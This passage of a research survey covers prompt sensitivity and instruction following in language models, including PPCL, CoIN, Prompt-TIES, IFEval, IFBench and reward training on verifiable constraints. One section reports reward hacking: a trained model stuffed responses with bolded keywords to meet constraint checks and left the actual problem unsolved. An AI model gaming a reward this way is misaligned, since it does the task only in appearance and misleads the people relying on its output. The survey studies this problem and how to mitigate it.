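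Neither PPCL nor CoIN reliably beat training on varied templates alone. CoIN had the highest average Rouge-L on Qwen3-8B, at 0.673, but on the other models both methods at best matched the best template schedule. The researchers tuned the weight of the PPCL term on only the two small models and did not tune CoIN's settings at all, so better settings might narrow the difference.

PPCL did make models more consistent on familiar tasks. For new questions from the training tasks, Llama3.2-1B had a divergence between templates of 0.109 after ordinary tuning and 0.024 after PPCL. But the consistency it learned on particular templates and tasks did not carry over to the unseen tasks, where divergence was higher after PPCL (0.088) than after ordinary tuning (0.070).

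CoIN fails for a different reason. It compares hidden states at the last token of the correct answer, where it separated questions far better than any other method. But the model has to choose an answer at the end of the prompt, before any answer exists. At that point, CoIN's advantage was at most 0.03 in the Qwen models, and in the Llama models it did worse than the best template schedule.

In his thesis, Sadrieh tried to fix this by applying the penalty at the end of the prompt in the two small models. This raised the separation there to 0.61, from 0.21 in Llama3.2-1B and 0.08 in Qwen3-0.6B, but neither model became more robust. Average Rouge-L fell by 0.4 points in Llama3.2-1B and 4.4 points in Qwen3-0.6B. Among the other training methods, those with better separation at the end of the prompt also had higher scores, but increasing the separation directly did not raise scores.

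### When templates pull in different directions

In training, a gradient gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the loss. Sadrieh and Štefánik calculated a separate gradient for each template of the same examples. At least two templates gave opposite directions for 57% of the weights in Llama3.2-1B and 64% of the trained weights in Llama3.1-8B. With five templates, random signs would conflict for about 94% of weights, so the gradients partly agree. Averaging them still cancelled about a fifth of the update's size. The conflict was greatest in the early layers, which are closest to the wording of the prompt.

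The paper uses this conflict to explain why one template per batch works better than putting every template of an example into the same batch, but its scores give the explanation little support. Mixed batches had a slightly higher worst-template score in three of the four models, and the averages differed by no more than 0.01. In the thesis, which used a somewhat smaller set of training templates, randomly shuffled batches had the highest average of the three schedules in every model except Llama3.2-1B.

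The number of templates seems to matter more than the schedule. In the thesis, each additional template generally raised scores, though by less each time. Choosing one good template was no substitute for using several, partly because the two small models had the same best template on only about 30% of datasets.

Sadrieh also tried to resolve the conflict directly. His method Prompt-TIES, which adapts a technique for combining separately trained models, has three steps:

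1. For each template, set the smallest 20% of the gradient's entries to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining entries and take the sign of the total.
3. Average only the entries that have that sign.

Suppose three templates produce gradients of +0.6, +0.3 and −0.5 for the same weight. Their ordinary average is about +0.13. Their sum is +0.4, so Prompt-TIES takes the positive sign and averages only the two positive entries, which gives +0.45. A variant called Prompt-DARE randomly drops 20% of the entries in the first step and scales up the rest to compensate.

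Prompt-TIES was meant to reduce changes in the scores on individual questions across templates. In the thesis, the interaction between template and question accounted for 54% of the variability per question, so choosing a single good template could not remove it. Sadrieh measured the effect by taking the variance of each question's score across templates and averaging it over the questions that the model got right with at least one template. Compared with training on the same mixed batches without merging, Prompt-TIES cut this variance from 0.119 to 0.067 in Llama3.2-1B and from 0.111 to 0.056 in Qwen3-0.6B. Average scores fell by less than 0.01.

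The ordinary spread changed much less, from 0.325 to 0.290 in Llama3.2-1B and from 0.192 to 0.183 in Qwen3-0.6B. Greater consistency doesn't guarantee better answers. In a sample of six questions that the comparison model had answered especially inconsistently, Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template for four, but one of those four answers was wrong.

### How much depends on size?

In the thesis section "Scale sets the regime", Sadrieh argues that model size largely determines how sensitive a model is and that training methods make smaller differences within that level. Sadrieh's evidence is the variance per question. The table compares ordinary tuning with Prompt-TIES when the model writes its answer, scored with Rouge-L, and when it ranks the given options.

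| Model | Written answers: ordinary → Prompt-TIES | Ranked options: ordinary → Prompt-TIES |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 0.149 → 0.067 | 0.156 → 0.151 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.036 → 0.026 | 0.165 → 0.149 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.133 → 0.056 | 0.065 → 0.063 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.033 → 0.034 | 0.059 → 0.058 |

With written answers, the small models varied about four times as much as the large ones. The large models had slightly less room to vary because their averages were higher, but this effect is far too small to explain a fourfold difference. With ranked options, the difference between sizes almost disappeared, as did most of the benefit of Prompt-TIES. This suggests the small models' extra instability came mainly from how they wrote their answers.

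Sadrieh prefers written answers because that is how people use models, and because ranking can hide large changes in what a model would write. Ranking may also be a poor measure of what these models know, since accuracy under ranking was only around 50% for all four models. But the claim that size determines sensitivity should hold under more than one scoring method, and it does not.

The comparison also mixes size with tuning method, since Sadrieh used LoRA only for the 8B models. Prompt-TIES gave little or no benefit in these models. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, because LoRA updates from different templates may not line up weight by weight. He also advises caution about Qwen3-8B, whose output layer he left untrained, unlike Llama3.1-8B's.

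The spread across whole datasets shows no consistent effect of model size. In Sadrieh and Štefánik's results after ordinary tuning, the spread was half as wide in the larger Llama model as in the smaller one, but slightly wider in the larger Qwen model.

### Tuning for one task

Many developers tune a model for a single task and use it only for that task. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) tested whether this tuning makes a model less sensitive to how its instruction is worded. Choi tuned Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using 10,000 query-passage pairs and one fixed instruction. Choi then measured the standard deviation of the models' scores across paraphrases of the instruction not used in tuning.

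The deviation fell by 54% to 71% in the 1.7B and 4B models. The 8B model showed no reliable change, but it was already much less sensitive before tuning. Small models can therefore become much more robust to rewording through ordinary tuning, at least when the test task is the same as the training task.

A second task, judging whether a product matches a search, gave a less clear result. Tuning appeared to make Qwen3-8B more sensitive to rewording when the model wrote its answers, but not when Choi compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels. More than 99.8% of the written answers were valid labels, so formatting failures can't explain the difference.

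### Fixes that leave the weights alone

Other methods correct a model's answers after training. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk et al., 2025) compared several of these with two kinds of LoRA tuning. It tested eight instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, with 1B to 9B parameters, on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The prompts varied in layout but not wording, and the baseline was a prompt with two solved examples.

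Batch calibration worked best. Like contextual calibration, it removes a model's general preference for certain labels, but it estimates that preference from a batch of real questions instead of an empty input. For each label, it averages the log probability over the batch and subtracts that average from the label's log probability on each question. This narrowed the spread by a statistically significant amount in six of the eight models and raised average accuracy in all eight. But the method assumes the labels are about equally common. When 90% of the questions in each task had the same correct label, subtracting the average removed a preference that was partly justified, and batch calibration lost more than any other method.

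Template ensembles average a model's probabilities over several layouts of the same question. This study used five, which takes five times as much computation. The ensembles narrowed the spread in four models but lowered accuracy, because one bad layout could distort the average.

LoRA tuning on varied layouts raised accuracy far more than the other methods, but it narrowed the spread in only one model, widened it in one, and made no significant difference to it in six. Adding a consistency penalty like PPCL's gave lower accuracy and a wider spread than LoRA without it. Like Choi's models, these were trained on the same tasks they were tested on, so that doesn't explain why the results differ from Choi's. One possible explanation is that solved examples in the baseline prompt had already removed much of the sensitivity that tuning would otherwise reduce.

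Seleznyov and colleagues also compared written answers with probability ranking. The table gives the standard deviation across layouts, in percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest in each family.

| Family | Sizes | Written answers | Ranked options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B, 3B, 8B | 5.5, 6.5, 5.5 | 4.5, 4.5, 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 6.0, 6.0, 7.0 | 4.0, 4.0, 2.0 |
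| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B | 14.0, 16.0 | 3.0, 1.5 |

In this study, the largest model in each family was the most consistent when ranking options, but size made no consistent difference when the models wrote their answers. Sadrieh's variance per question showed the reverse. The two studies used different tasks, measures and kinds of prompt variation, so neither scoring method supports a general conclusion about size.

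Two much larger models did better on a subset of ten tasks:

| Model | Accuracy | Spread | Spread with majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.3 | 16.1 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5 | 19.0 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

GPT-4.1 was only about two points more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B but had about a sixth of its spread, so the ceiling on scores can't explain the difference in spread. Seleznyov and colleagues conclude that scale improves robustness, but the models also had different developers and training, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4.1's size. The two large models still had spreads of 8 to 10 points on some tasks.

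Majority voting, the method in the last column, needs no access to a model's weights or probabilities. The user asks the same question in several layouts and keeps the most common answer, so a bad layout counts for only one vote. Voting narrowed the spread in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task without lowering average accuracy.

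## Can small models match large ones on IFEval, and does the skill carry over to new constraints?

On IFEval, the best-known test of verifiable constraints, good models with 4B parameters now score about as high as models with more than 100B. On IFBench, which uses less familiar constraints, larger models within a family still tend to score higher. But training matters so much that some small models beat far larger ones.

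### How IFEval scores a response

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues built IFEval from 25 types of constraint. Some set the number of words, sentences or paragraphs. Others require or forbid particular words, ask for a title or JSON output, or rule out commas or capital letters. Each type has many versions because the numbers and keywords change from prompt to prompt.

The researchers wrote 541 prompts in four steps. They appended one to three random constraints to a base request such as "write an essay", used a language model to find and remove illogical combinations, had a model rephrase each prompt, and then checked and edited every prompt by hand. Without the rephrasing, a model that had learned only one wording of a constraint would look better than it is.

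A program checks each constraint. Strict scoring tests the response as the model wrote it, so a response can fail for a trivial reason, such as bold type around a required closing phrase. Loose scoring also tests seven edited versions, which cover every combination of three edits: deleting the first line, deleting the last line, and deleting the asterisks that mark bold or italic text. The response passes a constraint if any of the eight versions meets it.

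Suppose a prompt asks for a lunch invitation that has at least 25 words, contains no commas, and ends with the exact phrase "See you at noon." A model starts with the line "Sure, here it is:" and continues, "Hi Priya. The noodle place on Mill Street has a free table on Friday. Please join me for lunch." It ends with the required phrase in bold.

| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| At least 25 words | Pass (27 words) | Pass |
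| No commas | Fail (comma after "Sure") | Pass without the first line |
| Ends with the exact phrase | Fail (asterisks after it) | Pass without the asterisks |
| Constraint-level result | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Prompt-level result | Fail | Pass |

A model's four scores combine these results over all the prompts. In 2023, GPT-4 satisfied 76.9% of the prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring. It satisfied 83.6% and 85.4% of the individual constraints.

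The invitation also shows that loose scoring can be too lenient. Deleting the first line removes the comma but leaves only 23 words, so none of the eight versions meets all three constraints. The response still passes because the program allows a different version to satisfy each constraint. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend the loose score only as a complement to the strict one.

### IFEval scores by size

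The Qwen3.5 family shows how far small models have come. These are its developer's IFEval scores for four sizes:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 52.1 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 61.2 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | not given | 89.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | not given | 91.5 |

The scores for the two larger models come from Qwen's model card, and those for the two smaller ones come from Hugging Face's copy of a Qwen card, *Qwen3.5-0.8B*. Qwen also lists scores for two of OpenAI's open models, 88.2 for GPT-OSS-20B and 88.9 for GPT-OSS-120B. With 541 prompts, a score near 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the 4B model and GPT-OSS-120B are effectively tied.

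GPT-OSS-120B has 117B parameters but uses only about 5B of them for each token. Qwen3.5-9B uses all its parameters, so it does more computation per token even though it has one-thirteenth as many.

Below 4B, scores depend heavily on both size and reasoning. Thinking raised the 2B model's score by 17.4 points but lowered the 0.8B model's by 8.1. A likely explanation, given in the copied model card, is that the 0.8B model is more prone than larger models in its family to getting stuck in loops while thinking and may never finish its response. Thinking is off by default in the 0.8B model and on in the 4B, so comparing them at default settings would mix the effects of reasoning and size.

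Models of nearly equal size can also score very differently. Liquid AI, a company that makes models for phones and laptops, tested several models with 1B to 2B parameters. Its own LFM2.5-1.2B scored 86.2, compared with 63.3 for Gemma 3 1B and 52.4 for Llama 3.2 1B. The LFM2.5 score is higher than any of GPT-4's four scores from 2023.

### IFBench and unfamiliar constraints

A high IFEval score could mean that a model follows constraints well in general, or that its developer trained it on the same 25 types. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI made IFBench to separate these explanations. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 58 new types of constraint and 300 prompts. The requests come from previously unpublished real conversations with chatbots, and people checked that each constraint suited its request.

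Some IFBench constraints require counting, such as including exactly *k* numbers. Others restrict words and sentences, for example by requiring every *n*th word to be in French, two declarative sentences for every question, or only words whose lengths are prime numbers. There are also copying tasks, such as repeating the request with its first word changed instead of answering it.

Models did much worse on IFBench than on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues report that many leading models, some with as few as 2B parameters, scored above 80% on IFEval, but Qwen3-32B and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. They conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, learning its particular constraints but not how to follow constraints in general.

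The drop alone doesn't prove this, because the researchers chose IFBench's constraints to be challenging. A model with no special preparation for IFEval would also be better at avoiding commas than at alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables.

Liquid AI's results for very small models are stronger evidence, because some models with very different IFEval scores did about equally well on IFBench:

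| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 86.2 | 47.3 |
| Granite 4.0 H 1B | 80.1 | 24.9 |
| Granite 4.0 1B | 79.6 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (thinking off) | 73.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.3 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.4 | 15.9 |

Granite 4.0 1B led Gemma 3 1B by 16 points on IFEval but by only half a point on IFBench. If Granite were better at following constraints in general, some of its lead should have carried over. But about a fifth of the IFBench prompts may be easy for any tuned model and the rest too hard for nearly all models of this size, which would hide a real difference. LFM2.5-1.2B did far better on both tests, so its skill can't be confined to IFEval's constraints.

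Scores for larger models also spread out more on IFBench. The table gives the developers' figures, with thinking mode on for the four smaller Qwen3.5 models and the two Qwen3 models.

| Model | Total parameters | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8B | 21.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2B | 41.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 59.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | 64.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122B | 76.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | 65.1 |
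| GPT-OSS-120B | 117B | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30B | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 80B | 61.5 |

The score for Qwen3.5-122B comes from developers' figures collected in *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon report on training a model of similar size. The same collection gives the model 93.4 on IFEval. Qwen3.5 therefore gains 1.9 points on IFEval and 11.6 on IFBench between 9B and 122B. The 122B model uses only 10B parameters per token, about as many as the 9B, so its higher scores don't come from more computation per token.

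IFEval has become so easy that it no longer separates the better models. GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B all score 88.9 on it, but their IFBench scores are 69.0, 61.5 and 51.5. Qwen3.5-4B, which is one generation newer than the two Qwen3 models, beats the 30B model on IFBench and comes close to the 80B model.

IFBench may be losing some of its novelty too. Its constraints have been public since 2025, so developers can now train on similar ones. When Chang and colleagues screened about nine million public training samples, they removed only 130 that overlapped with IFBench and 21 that overlapped with IFEval, but text matching can't detect reworded constraints. A high score on either test also doesn't show whether the model would still follow the same instructions if the prompt were phrased differently. A later variant called IFEval++ tests this.

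### Why scores from different pages don't mix

Developers often publish different scores for the same model on the same test. The table compares Qwen's figures with Liquid AI's, some of which come from *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* (2026).

| Model and test | Qwen's figure | Liquid AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B on IFEval, thinking off | 68.2 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B on IFBench | 59.2 | 48.4 |
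| Qwen3.5-9B on IFBench | 64.5 | 56.5 |

Liquid AI's and Qwen's scores for the 9B model differ by 8 points, which is more than the 9B's lead over the 4B in Qwen's own results. Liquid AI reports a higher IFEval score for the 1.7B model than Qwen does, and its scores for Qwen3.5-4B and 9B on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, are four to five points higher. Because Liquid AI's scores are lower in some cases and higher in others, no single correction would make the two sets of results agree.

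Scoring rules account for some differences of this kind. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 8B model Tülu 3 scored 79.7% on IFEval with strict scoring and 82.8% with loose scoring. The same responses satisfied 85.1% and 87.5% of the individual constraints, respectively. An IFEval score reported without its scoring rule could be any of these four measures.

Generation and scoring settings also vary. Liquid AI's *IFBench* describes a public leaderboard that runs each prompt five times at a temperature of 0.6, which makes word choice moderately random, and uses loose scoring. Liquid AI tests compressed versions of models, cuts off runaway repetition and counts an empty response as a failure. Chang and colleagues use strict scoring. The copied Qwen card gives a temperature of 1.0 and a penalty on tokens that have already appeared, which could make some constraints harder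 to meet, such as using the same keyword five times.

These settings don't explain the gap for Qwen3.5-9B. If Liquid AI used loose scoring, that would have raised its score, but its score is the lower one. Liquid AI doesn't state in its article whether the Qwen models had thinking on, which could matter more than any other setting. The safest comparisons are between models that one group tested in the same way, though that group may know how to get the best from its own model and not from a rival's.

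### Training with verifiable rewards

Since a program can check these constraints, it can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Pyatkin and colleagues trained several models of about 7B to 8B in this way:

1. Take a request from a public instruction-tuning dataset and append one or more constraints. These come from the 25 IFEval types and from IFTrain, a set of 29 new types that don't overlap with IFBench. A list of conflicts prevents contradictory combinations.
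2. Have the model write 16 responses to the prompt.
3. Run the checking program for each constraint and add up the rewards for each response.
4. Compare the 16 totals. Adjust the weights so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely and those with below-average rewards become less likely.
5. Repeat with new prompts. A typical run took 2,000 steps and about a day on eight graphics cards.

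The comparison in step 4 is the core of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. GRPO requires only a way to tell which of the model's own responses are better, not an example of a perfect response.

The reward for a response to a prompt with *n* constraints is:

reward = Σᵢ *v*ᵢ × *m*ᵢ × *w*ᵢ

Here *v*ᵢ is the result of the program's check on constraint *i*, and *m*ᵢ and *w*ᵢ are a multiplier and a weight that can make some constraints count for more. Suppose *v*ᵢ is 1 if the response meets constraint *i* and 0 otherwise, and every multiplier and weight is 1. If four responses meet 4, 3, 3 and 2 of a prompt's four constraints, their average reward is 3. Training then makes the first response more likely and the last less likely, and has no direct effect on the middle two.

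In their instruction-following stage, Chang and colleagues gave each response a reward of 1 if it met every requirement and 0 otherwise. The same four responses would score 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the model would get no credit for meeting three constraints instead of two. This all-or-nothing reward matches the prompt-level pass rate, but the model can't learn from it when all its responses fail. If the four responses met 3, 3, 2 and 2 constraints, they would all score 0, while the summed reward would still be higher for the first two.

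Choosing prompts of suitable difficulty reduces this problem. Chang and colleagues discarded prompts that the model passed in at least seven of eight attempts, and those that a much larger teacher model failed in all four of its attempts. They kept 14,000 single-turn prompts, each with two to six constraints, and 13,000 longer conversations.

### What the training changed

Pyatkin and colleagues began their main experiment with an 8B version of Tülu 3 that had already been through instruction tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The table also includes the finished Tülu 3. AlpacaEval 2 uses an automated judge to compare a model's responses to general requests with those of a reference model.

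| 8B model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Finished Tülu 3 | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| Starting model after constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

The trained model scored 11.1 points higher on IFEval and 19.1 higher on IFBench than the model it started from. The paper's text instead compares it with the finished Tülu 3, which makes the IFEval gain about 10 points. The text also gives the trained model's IFBench score as 45.9, but the paper's tables give 44.6 and list 45.9 for a Qwen2.5 model.

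The training carried over in part to constraints the model had not been trained on. Accuracy rose from 7.0% to 48.1% on IFBench's word constraints and from 13.3% to 36.7% on its sentence constraints. Accuracy on counting constraints improved much less, from 45.3% to 53.1%. The trained model still failed more than half of the IFBench prompts.

Training on prompts with several constraints worked better than training on prompts with one. Pyatkin and colleagues varied the maximum number of constraints per training prompt from one to six, and the best IFBench score came from a maximum above one. Maximums of five or six also worked better than three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. Models are generally less likely to satisfy every constraint in a prompt when there are more of them, so the harder prompts may have given the models more to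 learn.

Adding more of IFEval's own constraint types to the training also raised the IFEval score but made less difference to IFBench, as one would expect if much of the learning is specific to a type of constraint. The range of numbers within a constraint had a similar effect. When the test set upper limits of 1 to 20 sentences, the model did worse if it had trained on limits of 20 to 40 than if it had trained on the same range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the same range, and often better.

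Leaving length or keyword constraints out of training lowered IFEval scores the most. Leaving out constraints on letter case or on detectable formats, such as titles and bullet points, made almost no difference.

Pyatkin and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from reinforcement learning or from the new prompts. They trained models on the same prompts with either GRPO or DPO. For DPO, they used the checking programs to find one response that met every constraint and another that didn't.

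| Starting point | Training method | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| After instruction tuning | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| After instruction tuning | GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| After instruction tuning and DPO | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| After instruction tuning and DPO | GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO was better in both cases, but it led by nine to ten points on IFEval and by only one to four on IFBench. All four IFBench scores were also far below the main experiment's 44.6. Restricting both methods to prompts for which some model had produced a perfect response may have removed the most useful prompts. Such prompts were hard to find because Llama-3.1-405B met every constraint in only 21% of its responses, and an older 8B Llama model did so in 6%.

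Scores also varied with the starting model. Training the Llama-3.1-8B base model directly gave an IFBench score of 54.1, compared with 44.6 when starting from Tülu 3, which was built on the same base. Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.7 when trained from the base model and 45.9 from the instruction-tuned one. The extra reasoning may explain these gaps better than the starting point does, because the base models wrote out their reasoning before answering and had a limit of 10,240 tokens per response instead of 2,048.

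### Meeting the constraints and failing the task

A reward based only on the constraints does not measure the quality of the response. In one of Pyatkin and colleagues' examples, the problem is how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and the response must have at least 972 words, six highlighted sections and certain keywords, including "interview" at least five times. The trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold and did not solve the problem. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the training.

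The damage seems to have gone beyond a few odd responses, as the AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. GPT-4.1 also preferred the starting model's responses to IFEval and IFBench prompts when it judged them without seeing the constraints. Knowledge and mathematics scores fell much less, from 68.7 to 66.4 on MMLU and from 84.3 to 83.2 on GSM8K.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct this with a second model that scores the general quality of a response. If *V* is the reward from the constraints and *S* is the quality score, the final reward *F* is:

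- *V* + 1 if *V* is above zero and *S* is above 7
- *V* − 0.5 if *V* is above zero and *S* is 7 or less
- *V* if *V* is zero or less

The threshold of 7 was roughly the average quality score over a large set of instructions. With weights of 1, a poor response that meets four constraints earns 3.5 and a good one that meets three earns 4. The model can therefore gain by missing a constraint if that makes the response good enough.

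This brought AlpacaEval back up to 31.6, but IFEval was 86.1 and IFBench was 30, so most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints disappeared. The run was shorter than usual and used 8 responses per prompt instead of 16, which may account for part of the loss. Still, the result suggests that some of the original IFBench gain came from meeting constraints at the expense of the task itself.

Another approach is to change the prompts. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) ask a model to draft a document from a topic and an outline, with constraints that apply only to certain sections. The main task has its own checks, so a page of repeated keywords would no longer pass. They found that training on these prompts was much less susceptible to reward hacking than training on IFTrain.

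### Judging what a program can't check

A simple program can't check many of the constraints people use, such as a friendly tone. VerIF, a method from Peng and colleagues, uses code to check "hard" constraints on length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to check "soft" ones such as style. The code gives a response 1 if it meets all the hard constraints and 0 otherwise, the model does the same for the soft ones, and the reward is the average of the two scores. For example, a response that meets every hard constraint but is too formal would get 0.5.

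The training set has about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints, of which roughly 78% are soft. Peng and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B, before its preference training, and removed parts of the method one at a time. These are prompt-level IFEval scores with strict scoring:

| Checks used in training | IFEval |
|---|---|
| No further training | 68.4 |
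| Code for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5 |
| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7 |
| QwQ-32B for soft constraints only | 76.2 |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7 |
| Code for hard, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9 |

IFEval contains only constraints that code can check, but adding a judge for soft constraints during training raised the score by almost ten points over code alone. Practice with soft constraints evidently helps with the ones code can check. The quality of the judge also mattered. Qwen2.5-72B is more than twice the size of QwQ-32B but doesn't reason at length, and the model trained with it scored 7.6 points lower than the one trained with QwQ-32B. A model trained with a 7B judge that imitates QwQ-32B scored 80.0, higher than the one trained with the 72B judge.

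AlpacaEval scores rose from 7.9 to 22.0 in this experiment but fell in Pyatkin and colleagues' study. Soft constraints may have discouraged empty repetition, but this model also had much more room to improve on general requests because it had not yet had preference training. When Peng and colleagues applied VerIF to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, IFEval rose from 59.9 to 75.6 while AlpacaEval slipped from 16.6 to 15.5. VerIF seems to avoid most of the drop in AlpacaEval, but the two studies started from different models, so we can't be sure the judge is the reason.

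The trained 8B model beat GPT-4o on IFEval, 84.5 to 79.9. Its scores also improved in the other settings, but stayed below GPT-4o's. On SysBench, which tests whether a model follows standing instructions from a chatbot's operator, it rose from 33.2 to 54.7, far below GPT-4o's 80.2. On the third turn of Multi-IF conversations, it scored 54.0 to GPT-4o's 59.3.

### Recipe and size

The Rufus-Air project offers an unusually clean view of what training can do at a fixed size. Three developers started from the same base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, which has 106B parameters and uses 12B for each token. Chang and colleagues tested all three results in the same way:

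| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3 | 79.5 | 29.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 83.0 | 33.6 |
| Rufus-Air | 95.4 | 76.9 |

The models have the same size and first stage of training, yet their IFBench scores differ by up to 47.6 points. Qwen3.5's score rises by 43.5 points from the 0.8B model to the 9B model. Later training can therefore matter as much on this test as a tenfold increase in parameters. Qwen3.5-4B's reported score of 59.2 also exceeds GLM-4.5-Air's by much more than the discrepancies between Qwen's and Liquid AI's figures.

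Much of Rufus-Air's advantage came before its developers rewarded it for following constraints. It scored 63.8 on IFBench after instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning and code. The instruction-following stage raised this to 77.8 and hardly changed its scores on reasoning tests. Chang and colleagues found that this stage helped more when the model had first learned to reason, and they suggest that a model needs to reason through complex instructions before it responds.

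Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B is the most striking case of a small model outperforming larger ones. The table gives Liquid AI's results on IFBench and LiveCodeBench v6.

| Model | Parameters | IFBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6B | 59.2 | 59.4 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1B | 34.1 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8B | 39.2 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.7B | 48.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.7B | 56.5 | 69.9 |

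Its lead over Qwen3.5-9B is weak evidence. With 300 prompts, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 2.8 points, as large as the lead, and Qwen reports 64.5 for the 9B model. The lead over the two Gemma models is 20 to 25 points, about twice the largest difference between the two developers' figures, so a change of settings is less likely to reverse it.

Liquid AI trained a small model on about 34 trillion tokens of text, or some 13,000 per parameter. It then trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, code and tool use, distilled them into one model, and finished with reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks. There is a similar contrast at about 1B parameters, where LFM2.5-1.2B was trained on 28 trillion tokens and Gemma 3 1B on 2 trillion. LFM2.5-1.2B's better scores may therefore owe as much to longer pretraining as to any special training on constraints.

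LFM2.5-2.6B can follow unfamiliar constraints about as well as some models three or four times larger. This doesn't rule out an effect of size, because Liquid AI didn't apply the same recipe to a larger model. The company's 1.2B model scored 47.3 on IFBench, 12 points below the 2.6B model, though the two also differ in training. LFM2.5-2.6B also doesn't match larger models on every task, since Qwen3.5-9B scored more than ten points higher in programming.

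## Why does success fall as constraints are added, and does it fall faster in small models?

IFEval and IFBench prompts have too few constraints to show how models perform on longer lists. In tests that vary the number of constraints, prompt-level pass rates fall as the list grows, for small and large models alike. This is partly because a longer list gives a response more ways to fail. In some tests, models also follow each constraint less reliably when given several at once. Small models often lose more from both effects, but not in every test.

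### The product model

If a model satisfies each constraint independently with probability *p*, it satisfies all *k* constraints with probability *p*ᵏ. The table compares two hypothetical models, in percent.

| Constraints | *p* = 0.95 | *p* = 0.85 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 85 | 10 |
| 2 | 90 | 72 | 18 |
| 5 | 77 | 44 | 33 |
| 10 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 20 | 36 | 4 | 32 |

A ten-point gap on one constraint grows to 33 points at five constraints and 40 at ten, then narrows with more because the weaker model's success rate is already low and has little room to fall. Small gains in reliability have a similarly large effect. Raising *p* from 0.95 to 0.98 lifts success at ten constraints from 60% to 82%.

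Each added constraint removes 5% of the stronger model's remaining successes and 15% of the weaker model's. The product model therefore predicts that weaker models always fall faster in relative terms. In percentage points, however, the weaker model can fall more slowly when both models are weak. Going from one constraint to three, a model with a *p* of 0.3 drops 27 points, from 30% to 2.7%, while one with a *p* of 0.2 drops 19 points, from 20% to 0.8%.

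This simple version assumes that all constraints are equally hard, that *p* stays the same as the list grows, and that failures are independent. None of these assumptions holds exactly for real models.

### Up to ten constraints on the same task

In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested the product model on language models, including three with fewer than ten billion parameters. Their benchmark, ManyIFEval, takes 216 writing tasks from IFEval and adds between one and ten constraints to each, so the task stays the same as the number of constraints grows. It draws the constraints from 15 of IFEval's 25 types and combines only those that don't conflict.

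Programs check every response, which matters more as the list of constraints gets longer. When GPT-4o judged responses to prompts with ten constraints, it passed 66% of them, while the programs passed 21%.

The table compares the actual results for five constraints with two predictions, all in percent. The first prediction is the fifth power of the model's success rate with a single constraint. The second is the fifth power of its constraint-level pass rate when it has five constraints to meet.

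| Model | One constraint alone | Each of five | Predicted from "alone" | Predicted from "each of five" | Actual, five | Actual, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 80 | 65 | 33 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91 | 81 | 62 | 35 | 37 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82 | 81 | 37 | 35 | 32 | 2 |
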